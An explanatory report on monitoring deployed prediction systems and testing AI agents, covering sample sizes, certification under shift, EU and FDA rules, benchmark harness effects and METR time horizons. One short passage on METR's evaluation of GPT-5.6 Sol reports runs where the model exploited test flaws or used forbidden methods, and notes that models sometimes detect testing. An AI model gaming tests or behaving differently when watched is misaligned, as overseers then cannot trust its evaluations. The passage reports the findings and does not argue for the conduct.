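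The criteria need to be fixed early because a team that has spent a year on an alarm can usually find a reason to discount a bad month. The plan should also specify who can switch the alarm off. Mechanics need to stay practised at routine inspections so that the plant can return to them if the alarm is switched off.

Hospitals rarely report following a model up in this way. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 articles on 56 models in clinical use. Researchers had tested 27% of the models on outside data and updated 13% after putting them into use. The 13% figure may be too low, since some hospitals may have updated their models after the articles appeared.

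### What monitoring can detect, and how soon

Once the alarm is in use, the engineers can monitor its inputs, its outputs or the outcomes.

| Monitored | What it can detect | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Broken sensors, missing values, loads outside the training range | Any change in the outcome at the same inputs | Minutes to days |
| Outputs | A change in how often the alarm sounds | Whether the change is justified | Minutes to days |
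| Outcomes | Lost accuracy or calibration, whatever the cause | Small changes, until enough cases accumulate | Weeks to years |

Output monitoring can detect a change very quickly. In the earlier example of noisier sensors at plant B, the alarm rate rose from 5.85% to 10.8% of pumps. About 210 readings give an 80% chance of detecting that rise, and the plant gets 10,000 from one round of its pumps. But the engineers would still have to find out whether the sensors had become noisier or more pumps were wearing out.

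If a supplier changes the lubricant so that bearings fail sooner at the same vibration and load, the predictor's inputs and outputs may not change at first, and the problem shows up only in the breakdowns. Monitoring outcomes is therefore necessary, but it means waiting for them to occur. A bank that forecasts default within a year has to wait a year to see whether this month's forecasts were right. Mechanics' repairs also distort the failure record, so the engineers need the inspection log, or a few randomly skipped inspections, to interpret it.

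### How many outcomes it takes to notice a fall

Suppose a predictor's accuracy has been 90% and its users want to know if it drops to 85%. They need labelled cases, meaning cases whose true outcome someone has established. The standard formula for the number is

n = [1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting apparent rises as well as falls, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With 0.90 and 0.85, this is (0.588 + 0.300)²/0.0025, or about 315 cases.

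The table converts this into waiting time for a small site that labels 10 cases a week and a larger one that labels 100.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labelled cases needed | Weeks at 10 a week | Weeks at 100 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86 | 9 | 1 |
| 85% | 315 | 32 | 3 |
| 88% | 1,855 | 186 | 19 |

The small site would need over seven months to notice a fall of five points, plus the time each outcome takes to appear. In that time the predictor would make about 16 extra mistakes among the labelled cases. If the site labels only one case in ten, the predictor would make about 160 in all.

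Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula assumes the 90% is known exactly. If the site estimated it from a sample, it would need about 685 labelled cases from before the change and 685 from after. Testing more often doesn't solve the problem, because it makes false alarms more likely. A team that tests at the 5% level 20 times as data accumulate has about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm.

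The cumulative sum chart, long used in factories, is designed for continuous checking. To watch for a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, the user adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.405, to a running score after each wrong forecast and subtracts 0.057 after each right one, never letting the score go below zero. If the alarm limit is 3, the score takes roughly 180 cases on average to cross it after accuracy falls to 85%, and about 40 after a fall to 70%. If accuracy stays at 90%, there is a false alarm about once every 2,000 cases. Small sites can also pool their outcomes, although a problem at one site may then not show in the average.

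### Declining unfamiliar cases

Monitoring is slow, so it helps if the predictor avoids some mistakes from the start by abstaining, which means passing a case to a person or the old procedure. The pump alarm could abstain when the load is higher than any in its training data or when its forecast is too uncertain.

Abstention works only if the system can detect the cases it is likely to get wrong, which is hardest on unfamiliar data. The networks trained without strong cyclones produced plausible forecasts of moderate storms when the actual storms were strong, and uncertainty estimates for models of atoms were sometimes lower where the errors were larger.

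*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a system that answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold can earn a certificate that its answers meet a target accuracy. If the target is 90%, the tester counts the errors in a sample of n labelled answers and grants the certificate if the chance of seeing so few errors would be at most 5% at a true error rate of 10%. Even with no errors, this requires 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so the sample must contain at least 29 answers.

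A system that makes some errors needs many more labelled answers. If its true error rate is 5%, it needs 179 for an 80% chance of being certified. Certifying 50 groups of cases separately, with the same overall chance of a mistaken certificate, takes 450 per group. If the true error rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407, because 9% is hard to distinguish from 10%.

Raising the accuracy target can also leave many cases unanswered. A model that classified skin lesions correctly 86% of the time could answer every case at a certified accuracy of 80%, but only 52% of cases at 90%. A clinic would need enough dermatologists to handle the rest.

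### Certificates after a shift

A certificate applies only to the distribution the sample came from. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when that distribution changes, using five models that sort requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants. They created a label shift by raising the share of out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the categories. Separately, they created a conditional shift by turning some of the models' confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests.

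| Shift | Remedy | Accuracy on answered requests | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | None | 75.3% | Not given |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with the true frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with estimated frequencies | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional shift, 5% severity | Set new thresholds with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
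| Conditional shift, 10% severity | Set new thresholds with new labels | None answered | 0% |

Under label shift, reweighting brought accuracy back above 90%, but the system then declined more than half of all requests. When reweighting relied on estimates of the new label frequencies, the system answered more requests, but its accuracy fell short of 90%.

Conditional shift is worse for two reasons. The requests look the same as before, so reweighting doesn't help and the operator has to pay for new labels. The new errors also occur among the answers the system was most confident about, so a stricter threshold doesn't filter them out. At 10% severity, these errors alone probably use up the whole 10% allowance, which would explain why no threshold could be certified.

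Monitoring didn't make up for this. The researchers' monitor labelled 5% of requests and tested for a change at 40 points, with a stricter significance level to allow for repeated testing. Within 2,000 checks, it detected a conditional shift of 2.5% severity only 11.3% of the time. A single test would need about 1,200 labelled cases to detect a fall from 90% to 87.5%, according to the formula above. An operator who labels one request in 20 would have to handle about 24,000 requests to collect them.

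The researchers created these shifts artificially in one data set, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere, but the reasons conditional shift was harder to repair and notice should still apply.

### Written limits on where a system may run

Engineers often know in advance that some conditions are unsafe for a predictor. They can exclude these with an operational design domain, a written statement of the conditions a system is designed to work in. For driving systems, it can specify road types, speeds, weather and times of day.

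UN Regulation No. 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, is a current example. It confines these systems to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and later amendments raised it to 130 km/h. When the car is about to leave these conditions, the system must prompt the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't respond, bring the car to a safe stop.

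Aircraft manuals have long set similar limits, for instance on flying in icy conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also uses the term "operational design domain" in its machine learning guidance, and asks developers to show that their training data are complete and representative of that domain.

For the pump alarm, the document might name the make of pump, the sensor and its position, the range of loads and the lubricant. Software can enforce the load limit by abstaining when the load is out of range. It can't enforce the lubricant limit if nobody records the lubricant, so someone at the plant has to be responsible for reporting a change. The alarm then goes back to silent running when the sensor or lubricant changes, without waiting for 315 outcomes.

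### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these checks for high-risk systems. These include many systems that affect access to jobs, credit and public services, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, training and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also reflect the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Developers must look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

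The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the instructions must state that level. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. This feedback requirement would matter for crime-forecasting software that learns from the arrests it prompts, but it doesn't address a cancer model that never retrains and still harms patients by changing who gets treatment.

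Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or a test for whether data suit a new setting. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies shortcomings in how Article 15 deals with robustness.

As of October 2026, these duties don't yet apply. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance on plans for monitoring systems after release.

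Models on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements as long as their design doesn't change significantly. This spares companies the cost of certifying old systems again, but it may discourage them from improving a predictor that has started to fail.

The pump alarm might not be covered by these rules. The European Union now limits the term "safety component" to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and excludes those meant only to improve performance or efficiency. An alarm sold to save on maintenance is probably not a safety component, but one meant to stop a pump from injuring someone may be. AI safety components in machinery will come mainly under separate machinery rules, which the Commission must update by August 2028.

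### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for some updates before they make them. The FDA reviews a plan for the updates together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their effects.

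A company that sells a sepsis model could, for example, plan to recalibrate it every year and release the new version only if it did at least as well as the old one on later patients. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application. The FDA allows only limited changes to a device's intended use, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). A plan to recalibrate a model for adults would therefore not normally let the company start selling it for children.

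The FDA issued the first final version of this guidance in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025. The guidance is a set of recommendations, and Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the agency as saying that such documents create no legally enforceable duties. By September 2026, an international forum of device regulators had also published final guidance on these plans, which covers medical software in general.

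Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about the benefits and risks of these devices before they go on sale, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is a proposal for discussion, with comments open until 19 October 2026. It could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but monitoring would offer weak protection at a clinic that labels ten cases a week and needs seven months to notice a five-point fall in accuracy.

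## Apply the checks to general-purpose AI systems

The engineers could also use a large language model, a predictor that wasn't built specifically for pumps. It is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text (Y) from the text before it (X). Developers fit the model to an enormous body of text and code, then train it further, partly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

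An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act. The model writes a command, such as one to run code. The software, called a harness or scaffold, carries out the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing its next command.

### Why the checks are harder to carry out

Unlike the engineers, who know which loads plant A's records cover, users of a language model rarely know what its training data covers, because developers disclose little about it. As a result, users can't measure coverage directly, and they often can't tell whether a test question or its answer was in the training data.

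Changing the harness can also change the result, even if the model and the task stay the same, because the harness determines which tools the model can use and how much of its earlier work it can still read. The harness therefore belongs on the list of differences between source and target.

An agent's actions also change its later inputs. If it misreads a file at the third step, every later step starts from that mistake. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the task. The agent then completes only about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) of such tasks. Real agents can do better because they sometimes notice and fix their errors. This is easier with a faulty program, which may produce an error message, than with a bad maintenance plan, which won't.

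### Two views of broad training

One view is that training on so much material makes most tasks familiar. A learned weather model can forecast record-breaking weather in London because it was trained on similar conditions elsewhere, and a language model might handle a new scheduling problem because it was trained on thousands of others. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 offers some support for this view. Its turn-based games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, in its more favourable harness, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

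The opposing view is that broad training makes it hard to see where coverage ends. A language model can write a fluent answer to almost any request, whether or not its training prepared it for that request. A task's difficulty for people is also an unreliable guide to coverage. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

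Both views can be right, because broad training can raise the average success rate while users still can't tell which third their own task belongs to.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. The table shows the scores at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

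| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The best run in the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

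A company that plans to use the model with OpenAI's context features should give more weight to the 99.9% score, and one whose own software keeps only written notes should give more weight to the 62.7% score. Comparing two models requires using the same harness for both. TNW admits that its launch coverage, like many other reports, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. The older model was also sensitive to its harness, as the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates. The two settings retain reasoning and condense long conversations.

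### How success varies between fields

METR measures an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task it has an even chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which may be much longer than the agent takes.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared models' time horizons across existing benchmarks. The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons grew at similar rates in most fields but much more slowly in self-driving. METR warned that benchmarks are probably easier than real work in the same field, because developers can easily train models on tasks that are cheap to run and score.

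Specific gaps can close quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a newer version of one of those computer-use tests. Anthropic reported the score itself, and scores on different versions aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that anyone relying on the 2025 comparison should look for newer results.

The newest models still perform better in some fields than in others. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on a general index but trailed Claude Opus 5.5 at programming and several other models at knowledge work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall across 11 professional fields but found it weak at software engineering. A buyer who wants a coding agent would learn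 more from software scores than from either overall ranking.

### What a higher reliability requirement costs

An even chance of success is too low for most uses. METR models how success falls as tasks get longer with the formula

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h/t)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6. An 80% chance of success means log-odds of 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39/0.6, or 2.3, doublings shorter than h. That makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

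GPT-5 roughly fits this pattern. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes, compared with 28 from the formula. For 99% reliability, the formula gives about 40 seconds, but a simpler model gives two minutes by assuming that every minute of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on the method and on any faulty tasks.

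The horizons are uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026, and the best models had reached that limit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better supported than any claim that a model can handle a task of a given length.

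Repeating each question is another way to measure reliability. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model's success rate on each attempt would be about 91%, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. If it always got the same 62.5% right and always failed on the rest, the rate would be only 62.5%. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer would help in the first case but not in the second.

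### Benchmarks compared with daily work

Companies that build AI agents have begun to publish how well the agents perform on the companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by task, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 35% for launching a training run and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

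Part of the rise since March may come from a change in the tasks. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Suppose half the tasks are monitoring, of which the agent completes 79%, and half are serving code, of which it completes 25%. The average is 52%. If staff shift toward monitoring until it makes up 80% of the tasks, the average rises to 68% with no improvement in the agent. If they delegate harder tasks instead, the average understates the improvement.

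In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses such figures to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He estimates that the 80% horizon in real use is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. His OpenAI estimate already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

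These lengths aren't fully comparable, because METR times people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, horizons in real use would be three to four times shorter than the benchmarks imply. Naam's conclusion that benchmark horizons overstate performance at work is well supported, but the size of the gap depends on his adjustments.

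Other recent tests had results in the same direction. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organization Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Two of the six held the top places on Epoch's index of benchmark results. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

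General-purpose AI systems can succeed in live use when the task is narrow. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. A factory with a similar line would learn more from this result than from a general benchmark, but it would still have to decide whether it could tolerate one failure in 25.

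Scores can also depend on how testers treat rule-breaking. In a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test or used a forbidden method. Such runs resemble leakage, because they succeed through a shortcut that may not exist in real use. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests weaker evidence of their behaviour in use.

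### From more code to more software

An agent can complete its tasks and still add little to the final result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting website, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. The tools, up to and including autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but projects by 50% and software releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

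They attribute the difference to human work that the tools don't speed up, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula with this elasticity, and with equal weight on both kinds of effort,

output = [½ · (AI effort)⁻³ + ½ · (human effort)⁻³]^(−1/3)

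Both efforts start at 1. Raising AI effort to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by at most 26%. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but the calculation shows how a large gain on one task can produce a much smaller gain in the final result. The study compares matched developers instead of assigning tools at random, so some of the difference may come from developers who adopted the tools just as they became busier.

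### Agents that attempt open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined a whole project instead of separate tasks. The team took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Because the papers weren't public, the agent could not have found their answers online or in its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

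The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

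One question was how to detect distribution shift in a model for tabular data. The agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. A human expert called this generalization a huge leap.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggested that a different harness might have helped the agents, so the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness for that model. They saw nearly all the same failures. The evidence still covers only two research questions. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Newer models may do better, but METR's November results suggest that judgement is still a weakness, perhaps because developers have fewer automatically checkable examples of good judgement to train on.

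### A coding agent for maintenance planning

Suppose a supplier offers plant B a coding agent to plan maintenance. Mechanics send it requests, such as scheduling a bearing replacement on pump 12 this week. The agent reads the alarm log, the stock of spare parts and the staff rota, writes a program to find a suitable time, and updates the schedule. The supplier cites a high score on a coding benchmark as evidence that the agent will work. The engineers can begin by listing the differences between the benchmark tasks and the plant's maintenance planning.

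| | Coding benchmark | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained, with full instructions | Dependent on knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Harness | The developer's own | The plant's software, linked to its log and stock list |
| Outcome | The program passes automatic tests | Pumps keep running at a reasonable cost |
| Action | None | Mechanics follow the schedule |

Some relationships should carry over. Python works the same way at plant B, and two mechanics still can't do three jobs at once. But suppose pumps 7 and 8 supply the same boiler, so they must never stop together, and only the current planner knows this rule. The correct response to a request to stop pump 7 would then be different at plant B than at a plant without that boiler. Adding the rule to the agent's instructions has the same effect as recording the make of pump had for the alarm.

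The engineers can't check coverage by removing records and refitting, because they have neither the model's training data nor the means to retrain it. They can write test requests about unusual conditions, such as two breakdowns on a holiday or a late delivery of parts. They should take the ordinary test requests from the plant's private records, which are unlikely to have been in the training data. They should run all the requests in the harness the plant will use. To test whether the agent works at other plants, they would also need requests from those plants.

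The agent also has to outperform the alternative, which might be the current planner or a simple program that schedules the most urgent repair first. A fair comparison should include the time people spend checking the agent's plans. If the planner has to review every plan in full, the agent may save little time, even if it writes code quickly.

If the agent does badly, the engineers can change its instructions or tools, or require a person to approve certain kinds of request. They then need to test it on new requests, because instructions adjusted to fix failures on the old requests will work better on those than on others.

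Once the agent is in use, its plans affect the records it later reads. If it keeps postponing the inspection of pump 12, the log will show no faults for that pump, and the agent may take this as evidence that the pump is sound. A few randomly chosen inspections would help reveal such errors. A silent trial would let the engineers compare the agent's plans with the planner's before anyone acts on the agent's plans.

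### What 300 tasks without a failure establish

Say the engineers draw 300 requests at random from the past year, and the agent handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. If mechanics send 100 requests a week, that still allows one bad plan every week. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

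The calculation holds only if the tested requests are representative of real ones. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and the agent never fails on them, while the other 10% come from weeks when part of the plant is shut down, and the agent fails on 30% of these requests. Its overall failure rate is then 3%, and a random sample of 300 requests would have only about a one-in-10,000 chance of containing no failures. But if the supplier tested only routine requests, the agent would pass all 300. That result would be compatible with any failure rate on the shutdown requests, so the overall rate could be as high as 10%.

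Near-copies weaken the test in a similar way. If the supplier wrote 300 requests by changing the names and dates in ten originals, and the agent handles all versions of an original alike, the engineers have only ten independent results. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Even with 300 independent requests, a grader who notices only half of the bad plans raises the limit from 1% to 2%.

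The limit applies to one version of the model in one harness. By TecAdmin's count, four companies released eight new models between 9 and 18 November 2026, and suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. The plant could therefore end up with an untested agent without having changed anything. The engineers should ask the supplier to announce model changes in advance, and keep a private set of recent requests for testing each new version before letting it work on the schedule.
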